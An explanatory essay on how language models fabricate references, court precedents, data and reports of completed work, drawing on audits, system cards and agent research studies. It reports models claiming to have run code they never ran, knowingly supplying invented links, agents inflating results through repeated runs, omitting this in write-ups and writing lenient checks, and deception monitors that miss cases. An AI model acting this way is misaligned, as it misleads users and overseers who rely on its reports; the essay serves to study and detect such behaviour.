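Even when a model cites a real paper, it often gets the authors wrong. Among the references with working identifiers, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. In most of the wrong lists, the first author was correct and the model had invented the others.

A likely reason is that articles usually refer to earlier work by the first author's name followed by "et al.", so that name appears repeatedly next to the subject in the training text. The other names may appear only in full reference lists and on the paper itself. The model learns that several more names should follow the first, and it supplies names that are common in the field.

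Two models can therefore look equally good until someone checks the authors:

| Model | Real paper with working identifier | Authors right, among those | Right in every part, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

Even Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best overall result of the 26 models, made at least one mistake in nearly half its responses. Many of the errors in author lists were avoidable, because Topaz and colleagues accepted the first author followed by "et al." But they had asked for complete references, which may have encouraged the models to fill in names they did not know.

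A model can also give a real paper the wrong identifier. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease, but gave the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. PubMed's identifiers are plain numbers, and most numbers of the right length belong to some paper. A user who clicks the link and sees a real page may not notice that it is the wrong one.

### Why the lowest fabrication rate is misleading

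Claude Opus 4.8 invented a reference in 10.2% of its responses and declined to answer in 52.1%, saying it could not supply reliable details. Of the references it gave, 21.3% were false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented a reference in 13.0% of its responses. So a reference from Claude Opus 4.8 was more likely to be false than one from the older model, even though its overall rate of invented references was lower.

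Declining is still better than inventing a reference. For every 100 requests, Claude Opus 4.8 would give the user about ten false references, compared with 13 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. But its refusals only partly matched the gaps in its knowledge, and it sometimes gave a false reference when it should have declined. Only one other model, Claude Haiku 4.5, declined more than 3% of the time.

### Why other tests give different rates

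Naser's March 2026 audit covered ten models and 69,557 references in four academic fields. The share he classified as hallucinated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the share the models actually invented was lower.

He scored each reference from 0 to 100 according to how closely its title, authors and year matched a record in one of three databases, and counted everything below 80 as hallucinated. Of the references he counted this way, 58.3% had scored between 65 and 79. When he had a model with web search check 75 references in that range, it judged 71 of them to be real. Counting the whole range as real reduces the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%, and changes the comparisons between models:

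| Model | Rate with the strict threshold | Rate with the looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Under the strict threshold, OpenAI's newer model seems to have cut false references by three quarters, but under the looser one it cut them by less than half. Anthropic's newer model does slightly worse than its predecessor under both.

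Only 6% of the references that Naser classified as hallucinated bore no detectable resemblance to a real publication, and 31% looked like corrupted versions of real titles. He concludes that models mostly distort papers they have partly memorized, as in the constructed example, and seldom invent one from nothing.

The models did best on well-known work. Using the strict threshold, Naser found the lowest error rate in artificial intelligence and language processing (26.6%) and the highest in structural engineering (50.1%). All ten models also made more errors when he asked for "recent and influential" papers than when he asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. Older, famous papers have had more time to appear in reference lists.

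Titles were more likely to be real when several models produced them. Only 16.5% of the titles that just one model produced matched a real paper, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more produced. This test mostly finds famous papers, though, because those are the ones that several models can reproduce.

Naser also gave the models the same topics without asking for references, and found no formal references in 3,030 replies. He infers that the request causes the fabrication, but this is true only in a narrow sense, because a user who needs a reference has to ask for one.

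Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references, and GPT-4 had invented 18%.

The 18% for GPT-4 and the 35.3% for the models of 2026 come from different tasks, so they don't show that models have got worse. In a literature review, a model can choose the works it remembers best, while Topaz and colleagues wanted a reference for one particular sentence. Rates for the same model also differ widely between tests from the same year, and Agrawal and colleagues' rate for GPT-4 was more than twice Walters and Wilder's. Naser's audit used the same requests for GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5-mini did far better, so there has been real progress. But no single series of tests has measured how much there has been since 2023.

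### Invented references in the scientific record

A false reference does little harm if the author deletes it. To find out how many remain in papers, Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from three preprint servers, where researchers post papers that have not yet been peer reviewed.

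The researchers looked up each title in two large databases. They removed references to things other than academic works, then searched Google Scholar for the titles they hadn't found. A title missing there too might still have been real, because people misspell titles, software misreads them, and no index covers every obscure journal.

They dealt with this by using the years before 2023 as a baseline. The share of references that they could not match was roughly constant until late 2022 and then rose sharply. They assumed that ordinary errors continued at the old rate and attributed the excess to language models. If, for example, 1.0% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.4% had none in 2025, they would estimate that 0.4% were inventions. Their actual estimates for August 2025 were:

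| Collection | Main subjects | Invented references |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% |

They estimate 146,932 invented references in these four collections for all of 2025. The data end in August, so part of this figure assumes the trend continued through December. The method compares rates over time, so it can't show whether any particular reference was invented. Slower indexing of new papers would also look like a rise in fabrication.

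Other evidence points to language models, however. Fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing also have more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern holds for individual papers. The estimate is also conservative in one respect, because it counts only nonexistent titles and leaves out real papers cited with invented co-authors, an error that was very common in Topaz and colleagues' test.

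The false references are thinly spread. Most of the increase came from papers in which fewer than one reference in ten had no match, which suggests that many authors accepted a few chatbot suggestions without checking them. Papers in which at least half the references had no match became only slightly more common, though in their earlier audit Topaz and colleagues found a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were invented.

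Inexperienced authors were more likely to publish false references. On arXiv, last-named authors on affected papers had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than authors on comparable papers. Small teams also had higher rates of false references than large ones. A lack of checking could explain both findings, since a newcomer is less likely to notice that a title is unfamiliar, and a lone author has no coauthor who might notice it.

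### What reviewers and moderators missed

Computer scientists made the same mistake. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, checked every paper from four conferences on high-performance computing. They found no references to nonexistent titles in the 2021 proceedings, but 38 in the 2025 proceedings, spread across 13 of 353 papers. Some of these titles were reworded versions of real ones. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but none disclosed using it to generate references.

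Machine-learning conferences had the problem too. Bienz and colleagues report that GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, found invented references in 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 that reviewers had not flagged. It also found more than 100 in papers published by NeurIPS, another leading conference. NeurIPS accepts thousands of papers a year, each with dozens of references, so this is a small share. Still, the people who wrote and reviewed these papers were better placed than almost anyone to know that language models make things up.

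arXiv's moderators screen submissions but don't systematically check references. By August 2025, the papers they rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references of the papers they accepted, presumably because papers with careless references tend to have other faults. But moderators accept far more papers than they reject, so most of the invented references were in papers that they accepted (78.8%, by Zhao and colleagues' estimate).

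Peer review removed few of the invented references that remained. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The most prestigious tenth of journals had noticeably fewer invented references and the least prestigious tenth had more, but in between, prestige made no consistent difference.

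Reviewers are usually unpaid, and they read a paper to judge its argument and methods. Looking up 50 references would take hours, and before 2023 it would hardly ever have exposed an invented one.

Once a false reference is published, it also becomes harder to detect. Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite, even if it has never found the works. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that they could not link to any real publication. A careful author who searches for the title may therefore find an entry that seems to confirm the work exists.

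### False precedents in court

Citations of court decisions, like those of scientific papers, have a fixed form, with the names of the parties, a court, a year and a number. The best-known false ones come from *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim in New York against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist.

According to Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, the claimant's lawyers at first stood by the decisions when the court and the airline's lawyers questioned them. They submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a false opinion.

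Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Damien Charlotin had recorded 2,334 court cases involving hallucinated material worldwide by 23 November 2026. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, so his count omits inventions that nobody noticed. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to find.

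The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November, little more than halfway through the fourth quarter, Charlotin had logged 117 cases for that quarter. He mainly credits better models and tools for the decline. Lawyers may also have become more careful after reading about colleagues who got into trouble, and the database alone can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

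In October 2026, the High Court in London dealt with an invented precedent that a prosecutor had cited. A senior lawyer at the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales, had decided to continue a case against a boy who was 11 at the time of the alleged offence. Her written record of the decision cited a 2024 judgment called *R v J* three times. The court said this judgment "does not exist", as Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*. The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009.

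The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error made no difference to the outcome. They did not say how the citation got into the record. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), the Guardian understands that it came from an AI answer to an internet search. If so, the false name may have been a distorted version of the real one, like many of the titles in Naser's audit.

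The prosecutor wrote the record on 21 April, and the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The boy's lawyers discovered the problem only after they received the document in October. In July, the service had admitted to a similar failure in an extradition appeal. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* recounts how two nonexistent decisions passed from one lawyer's document into another's, and nobody noticed them when the court first considered the appeal.

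Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 confirmed and suspected British cases by late October. Most of this year's errors came from people without legal training who were representing themselves, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). These people can't afford a lawyer or don't want one, and they are among the least able to recognize a false precedent.

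### How far the developers were right

These events confirm much of what worried the developers in 2022. They feared that users would not notice invented facts, and experienced lawyers, scientists and reviewers did miss them. The errors also affected people who had not used a chatbot, such as the airline's lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, who had to search for decisions that had never existed.

But invented references are also among the easiest fabrications to check. Every one in print got there because nobody looked it up, or because somebody did and ignored the result. OpenAI had warned users about such errors when it released ChatGPT. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers kept relying on the invented decisions after others had told them that the decisions could not be found.

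People evidently catch or avoid most of these errors. Even models from 2026 invented 35.3% of the references that Topaz and colleagues asked for, while an estimated 0.27% of references in biomedical articles were invented. The figures are not directly comparable, because researchers still find many references without a chatbot and many chatbots can now search the web, but the size of the gap suggests that human checking matters a great deal.

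The number of invented references in print is roughly the number that authors take from models, times the share that the models invent, times the share of inventions that nobody catches. Suppose authors take a million references from a model that invents 20% of them, and miss one invention in ten. Then 20,000 false references reach print. If a better model invents only 5%, but authors take four million references from it and check them just as carefully, 20,000 still reach print. Heavier use may be why Zhao and colleagues saw the fastest growth after mid-2024, when models were already much better than the first ChatGPT. Authors may also check less as models improve, as OpenAI warned in the GPT-4 system card.

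Users are therefore not the only ones to blame. Many invented references are what Evans and colleagues called negligent falsehoods, because questioning a model about a reference can reveal that the reference is doubtful. Developers can also train a model to withhold references, as Claude Opus 4.8's refusals show, although it still invented about a fifth of the references it gave.

The evidence of serious harm is weaker. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The judges in both of the English prosecutors' cases found that the false precedents had not affected the result. Zhao and colleagues measured how many invented references got into scientific papers, but not whether any led a reader to a wrong conclusion. They add that references to real papers that do not support the claim are probably more common than invented ones and harder to detect.

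## How do models invent data, results and completed work?

A model can invent a number as easily as a reference. The invented number is harder to catch because no index lists every measurement people have taken, whereas anyone can look up a paper's title.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot without web access how well five species of moss recover from a month of drought. The training text contains many tables of similar results, so the model can predict the column headings, the species names, and that each row will have a percentage with a margin of error. Only the digits are uncertain, and the model picks them just as it picked "June" for Edith Marlow. It might write "41.3 ± 2.8", which looks more like careful work than "about 40%" would, although nobody measured either figure.

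Reports of completed work are just as predictable. Scientific papers and software logs are full of sentences such as "We surveyed 412 adults" and "All 36 tests passed". The people who wrote them had usually done the work first, but the training text contains only the sentences. A model learns where such sentences occur, and it can write one even if no survey or test took place.

A chatbot needs tools to do tasks such as running code. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and other software recognises it, runs the code and adds the result to the model's context. If the model writes "I ran the code and got 0.83" without making a request, no code runs, but the user sees the same sentence they could have seen if it had.

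Models may fill a gap in an answer with made-up figures, describe a file they never received, or report an action they never took.

### Missing charts and broken tools

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports tests of all these situations. For one of them, OpenAI took CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, and removed the charts. The right response is to point out that there is no chart. In another test, OpenAI disabled the model's web-browsing tool or made it return error codes, because earlier models had filled such gaps with invented information. In a third, it gave the model programming tasks with an obstacle it could not overcome, such as missing network access. The table shows the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive:

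| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about missing charts | 87% | 9% |
| Questions that need a broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Programming tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

OpenAI chose settings in which its earlier reasoning models had done especially badly, so these rates don't measure how common deception is in ordinary use. To estimate that, OpenAI used an automated monitor to check the two models' reasoning in a large, representative set of conversations. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's.

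On a separate set of examples, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. If it was equally accurate in ordinary conversations, its false alarms and missed cases nearly cancelled out, and the true rates were about 4.6% and 2.0%. But if deception was more common in the examples than in ordinary conversations, a larger share of the flags in ordinary conversations were false alarms. The monitor also flagged minor faults, such as leaving out sources the instructions required.

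The theory of rare facts doesn't explain why a model would describe a missing chart, because the context shows whether the user supplied an image and the model doesn't need to remember anything. One likely cause is that developers usually separate the text of web pages from the pictures, so pretraining text is full of passages that discuss a chart that isn't there.

Sometimes users don't know that a document they shared never reached the model. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay written by Anthropic's Claude and published by Hetzscholdt (2026), describes how uploads fail without warning. A scanned contract may contain no text that the software can read, or a link may lead to a login page. If the software adds no error message, the model receives little more than the request and perhaps a file name, and it writes what a summary of such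 a file would usually contain. The essay doesn't measure how often this happens, but its explanation is plausible. Users would have trouble noticing the problem, because most of them asked for a summary to avoid reading the document.

### Claims to have done the work

In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published a study of a pre-release version of o3. The model had no tool for running code, but it often claimed that it had run code. In one conversation, it said it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT. In another, a user asked for a large prime number, and the model claimed to have generated and tested one with a program. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model attributed the error to a copying mistake.

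Transluce searched for such conversations, so its examples don't show how common they are. It did find these claims more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. One explanation it offered is that OpenAI's software removes a model's earlier reasoning from the context when the user sends a new message. If the user then asks how the model got a number, the context contains the number but not the steps, so the model has to guess. This could explain the excuses, but not why the model claimed to have run code.

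In other cases, the model's reasoning contradicts its reply. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes a test in which OpenAI's researchers asked o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model, for a brownie recipe with online references. The model noted in its reasoning that it could not open web addresses, but it did not tell the user this and supplied made-up links. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini for the result of a piece of code and told it to carry out every step exactly as written. They report that the model sometimes claims to have completed tasks beyond its abilities, and that its reasoning frequently shows the deception to be intentional.

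### Rewards for looking finished

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to make such claims if the grader is easily fooled. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a finished task and nothing for admitting failure, and takes away L points when it catches a false report. If it catches a share c of false reports, then claiming success on an impossible task earns on average

(1 − c) − cL

This is above zero whenever c is less than 1/(1 + L). With no penalty, a false report gains points on average unless the grader catches every one. With a penalty of 1 point, the grader has to catch at least half of them to remove that gain. A grader that reads only the final message may catch very few, because an invented test result looks the same as a real one.

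OpenAI similarly says in the system card that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* suggests more specifically that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded fake tool calls as if they were real. This is a guess that outsiders can't check without OpenAI's training records.

To correct the problem, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting it could not do them. The large improvements in the table suggest that this worked, but OpenAI had trained the model on the same kinds of obstacles used in the tests. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a public set of questions that are unanswerable or lack necessary details. gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. The training may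 have taught the model to recognise particular obstacles more than to admit failure in general.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for training models to report when they have broken an instruction or taken an unintended shortcut. The company's system card for a later model, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, repeats the GPT-5 deception tests and adds two tests for faults found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking users for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

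### Overstated research

An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools and reading the results. Agents can now run experiments for days and write them up, so a false report may cover a whole research project.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two agents, based on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips to invent a new way of post-training a model. Epoch AI compared their methods with a human-developed one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5's achieved none.

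Both write-ups made the work look better than it was. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 between runs. The best of ten runs will score about 53, and someone who sees only that run will think the method works. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some results, while GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out.

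The agents didn't need to make up any numbers for this. Every score could have come from a real run, and a reader who checked the write-up against the saved results would have found that they matched. The write-ups also described the methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little and drew heavily on earlier work. GPT-6 Astra, which had evidently seen the human paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, and its write-up didn't mention the paper either.

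*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found more direct contradictions between papers and records. The researchers asked scientists, most from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, producing 135 papers. Their instructions spelled out the requirements for honest conduct, including that every number must come from an entry in the logs. An automated judge compared each paper with its code and logs.

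Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. The paper didn't match its code in 90 cases, reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and 68 papers claimed work that the agent had not done. Only two presented results typed directly into the code as if the code had computed them. The rates differed greatly between agents:

| Agent's model | Papers that failed the check, out of 15 | Numbers that contradict the evidence | False claims of completed work |
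|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 15 | 11 | 11 |

GPT-6 Astra did best, but it was also the judge, and a model may score work that resembles its own too generously. The comparison between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 is more trustworthy and shows a large improvement in the newer version.

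The check was also strict, since a single violation failed a paper. When Lee and colleagues accepted papers that met at least 90% of the integrity conditions, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed on nine papers each and GPT-6 Astra on 13. The other six agents still failed on every paper, so strictness alone doesn't explain their results.

Some of the false claims came from careless checking. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program for starting the experiments included them at only one. It then copied that program's list of experiments into a second program, which was meant to check that everything had run. The second program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 projects and found overly lenient checking of this sort in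 58.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came to a more favorable conclusion about honesty. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' human authors rejected both results. But the researchers read the agents' code and work records and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better conclusion. The agents had begun with more marketable claims and dropped them in favor of negative results. When a new result in one project seemed to overturn the agent's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

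The same model failed Lee and colleagues' check on all 15 papers. The results may differ partly because Kirgis and colleagues looked for deliberate distortion, while Lee and colleagues' judge also counted careless mistakes. Lee and colleagues also told their agents what a successful paper had to achieve, which made falling short more obvious, whereas Kirgis and colleagues gave theirs open questions, to which a negative result was an acceptable answer. Two projects are also too few to show that such behavior is rare, and the agents' papers still overstated what they had found. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried only a few signals from inside a model before concluding that no useful ones existed.

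### Error or deception?

Some of o3's fabrications look like imitation of human writing. It may write that a task took the whole weekend when it produced the answer in under a minute. The false detail gives the model no obvious advantage, but a person who had done the work might write the same thing. On this view, the model is continuing a conversation in which it plays a human expert, so it predicts the kind of detail an expert would give.

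A model's claim is more likely to be a learned strategy if it would have earned a reward in training. For example, a grader who believes that the model ran the code will probably give the answer a better score. Pretraining and reinforcement learning can both contribute, because a model can learn to write such claims in pretraining and reinforcement learning can then make them more frequent.

A comparison of o3 with gpt-5-thinking offers some evidence that false reports have a different cause from factual errors. Deceptive responses about missing charts fell from 87% with o3 to 9% with gpt-5-thinking, while wrong answers on SimpleQA, which tests memory for facts, fell only from 46% to 40%. If the same statistical error caused both faults, the two rates would probably have fallen by more similar amounts. The evidence is not conclusive, because a missing chart is easier to detect than a gap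 in memory, and OpenAI also reports that factual errors in long answers fell by more than 80% after separate training to reduce them.

Whether this counts as deception depends on the definition. OpenAI calls a response deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, even without intent, so the 87% figure doesn't mean that o3 lied about 87% of the missing charts. Ren and colleagues complain that developers often treat tests of accuracy as tests of honesty. To test for lies about charts by their method, OpenAI would have to ask the model neutrally whether it had received an image, then check whether it described one after saying it hadn't.

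The invented recipe links come much closer to lying than the faulty checker's result does. The model that invented the links wrote in its reasoning that it could not open web addresses. The program that counted 41 of 41 runs gave the agent a wrong result, and the agent passed it on. The reruns to get good scores fall in between. The agents wrote in their reasoning that the reruns would falsely inflate the scores, but Owen and Bye consider it unclear how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. A model's written reasoning also may not accurately show what produced its answer, so even an apparent admission doesn't establish that the model was lying.

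### Data made to order

A model that invents data at a user's request is not making a mistake. In 2023 three eye researchers, Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare, tested how convincing such data could be. They asked GPT-4, in a version that could write and run programs, to create a data set in which one kind of cornea transplant gave better results than another. It produced records for 300 imaginary patients. In a real trial, the two operations had given similar results for up to two years.

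Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, two specialists in detecting false data, then examined the records at the request of the journal Nature. Many of the patients had names that didn't fit their recorded sex, and a suspicious number had ages ending in 7 or 8. Their eyesight before surgery was also uncorrelated with their eyesight afterward. The two are normally correlated in real patients, but a program that generates each column separately won't reproduce that correlation.

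This experiment shows what a dishonest researcher could do with a chatbot, but it doesn't measure how often a model invents data unasked. It also shows that a table can look real to a casual reader and still fail a statistical check. GPT-4's table was not designed to pass such checks, but a user who knew about them could ask for names, ages and correlations that would.

### Checking the record

The best evidence for a model's claim about its work is something the model didn't write. If a model says it ran code or searched the web, that evidence is the tool log, which the surrounding software keeps. If the log contains no calls, the model didn't do either. The model's own confirmation is much weaker evidence, since o3 defended its inventions when users challenged them.

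Rerunning an agent's code exposes reported results that the code can't produce, including numbers the agent made up or copied wrongly. It is less reliable for catching selective reporting, in which the agent makes many attempts and reports only a lucky score. If the program uses the same random numbers, it will reproduce that score exactly. With new random numbers, the score will usually fall. The log will also show how many attempts the agent made to get the original score.

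To check a summary of a document, the user can open the file and look for a few specific details from the answer. Hetzscholdt recommends in an essay that software tell users which parts of a file it read, and that answers quote the text they rely on. A user who suspects that the model never received an image can ask about a detail that only the image shows, such as the label on a chart's vertical axis, and compare the answer with the original.

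A user can ask for the raw data behind survey results or measurements, but a chatbot can generate a raw file as easily as a summary table. The file has to come from the people or instruments that collected the data. In a clinical trial, an auditor can compare the file with hospital records, which a model's output can't change.

These checks take time, and Owen and Bye point out that having to verify everything an agent reports makes the agent less useful for research. A reviewer who receives only a finished paper may not be able to do the checks at all. Lee and colleagues could find the contradictions because they required every agent to submit its code and logs with the paper.

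## Does giving the model outside sources stop fabrication?

People can use outside sources to catch a model's false claims after it answers. Retrieval gives the model such sources before it answers, to help it avoid making them. This reduces fabrication, but systems that search still get facts wrong. They also sometimes cite a real page for a claim that the page doesn't support.

### How retrieval changes the prediction

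Suppose a user asks a chatbot with web access which month Edith Marlow was born in. A typical system goes through five steps:

1. The model writes a search query, such as "Edith Marlow botanist born".
2. A search engine finds pages that match the query.
3. Software copies text from the best matches into the model's context, next to the question.
4. The model writes an answer.
5. The model adds citations that link its sentences to the pages.

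The third step matters most. If one of the pages contains the words "Marlow was born in March", the model no longer needs to find the month in its weights. Text that comes after a source usually agrees with it, so the probability of "March" might rise from about 8% to 97%. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compare this to taking an open-book exam.

The model still writes every sentence by prediction, and nothing forces it to copy the page. If the page describes Marlow's work on mosses but not her birth, the month is as uncertain as before, and the model may write "June" anyway. If the search returns an obituary of an Edwin Marlow born in October, "October" becomes a likely answer. The model also predicts the citation, so it may cite the page about mosses for "June" because biographical sentences usually cite a page about the person.

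### WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow

OpenAI tried retrieval a year before it released ChatGPT. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received the question, the text of the current page and a short summary of what it had done so far. It replied with a command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling down or quoting a passage. After browsing, it received the question and the passages it had quoted, and wrote its answer from them.

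GPT-3's training data did not include these commands, so people recorded about 6,000 demonstrations for it to imitate. Raters then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train a reward model. The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest.

The researchers required references mainly so that raters could judge the answers. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of anything from science to current events. John Schulman, a co-author, said on Talk RL that the raters didn't necessarily know anything about these topics. With references, they only had to decide whether the quoted passages supported an answer, instead of researching it themselves. But Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that this rewards a model for picking passages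 that raters find convincing, even if other evidence points the other way.

Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to answers written by people using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. Its remaining hallucinations were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources. It also sometimes relied on unreliable sources. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, it answered that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". GPT-3 avoided this mistake with a prompt that made it answer "I have no comment" to 49% of such questions, while WebGPT almost always gave an answer.

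DeepMind's GopherCite followed in March 2022. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained a model with 280 billion weights to give a claim, the title of a page and a quotation from it. While the model wrote the quotation, software allowed only tokens that continued an exact passage from the page, so the model could not invent the wording. But the claim came first:

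P(claim, quotation | question, pages) = P(claim | question, pages) × P(quotation | claim, question, pages)

GopherCite therefore picked a passage to fit a claim it had already written. Someone asked it which day the pubs ran dry in "9-3", a poem about a rugby match that New Zealand lost. It answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977", although that date was a Thursday, and accurately quoted four lines of the poem, none of which contains a date.

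Raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported by the quotation for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that needed an explanation. Answers and passages chosen by people scored 83.5% on the factual questions. When the software substituted "I don't know" for the 30% of answers with the lowest reward-model scores, the rates for the remaining answers rose to about 90% and 80%.

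Two months before ChatGPT's release, DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chatbot that could search Google. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) added two participants to the written conversation, one for search queries and one for the results. Some versions decided whether to search by predicting whether a query or a reply was more likely to be the next turn. The best version wrote eight replies, four of them with search results, and reward models chose between them. Raters judged 78% of its evidence-backed replies plausible and supported by the evidence.

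All three systems can be compared with the models they were built on:

| Original model | What the test counted | Original model, no search | With search and further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (WebGPT) | True answers on *TruthfulQA* | 58% | 75% |
| Gopher (GopherCite) | True answers on *TruthfulQA* | 31.0% | 22.4% |
| Chinchilla (Sparrow) | Fully true replies in conversation | 44% | 63% |

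These comparisons don't isolate the effect of search, because the systems on the right also had more training and chose the best of several answers. The figures for Sparrow come from a small check by some of its developers, who knew what they hoped to find. The first two rows also used different prompts and graders.

GopherCite's score declined partly because it gave an informative answer to 96.9% of the questions, compared with 82.2% for Gopher, and *TruthfulQA* counts an evasive answer as true. GopherCite's developers also gave the model whatever Google returned, while WebGPT's developers told their demonstrators and raters to favour trustworthy sources.

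### Why ChatGPT launched without search

Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT. People usually have follow-up questions, so he and his colleagues decided that the next version should hold a conversation. They built it on GPT-3.5 and gave it the ability to browse the web. But they later gave browsing less attention "because the model's internal knowledge was so good". They were more excited that it could help with programming.

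This is surprising because factuality was Schulman's biggest concern, and in his 2022 interview on Talk RL he had called retrieval a big part of the solution and said it would be useful at the very least for current events. But search adds little when the answer is already in the weights, and the friends and relatives who tried early versions may not have asked many questions about obscure subjects. He also told Patel that the chat model was better at recognising its own limits, and that fairly simple methods could greatly reduce blatant hallucination without eliminating it. He may therefore have expected training to prevent many of the fabrications that search would have prevented.

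### Real pages that don't support the claim

By early 2023, several companies offered search engines that answered in full sentences with citations. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat to 1,450 queries. They used two measures:

- Citation recall is the share of sentences about the world that their citations fully support.
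- Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they belong to.

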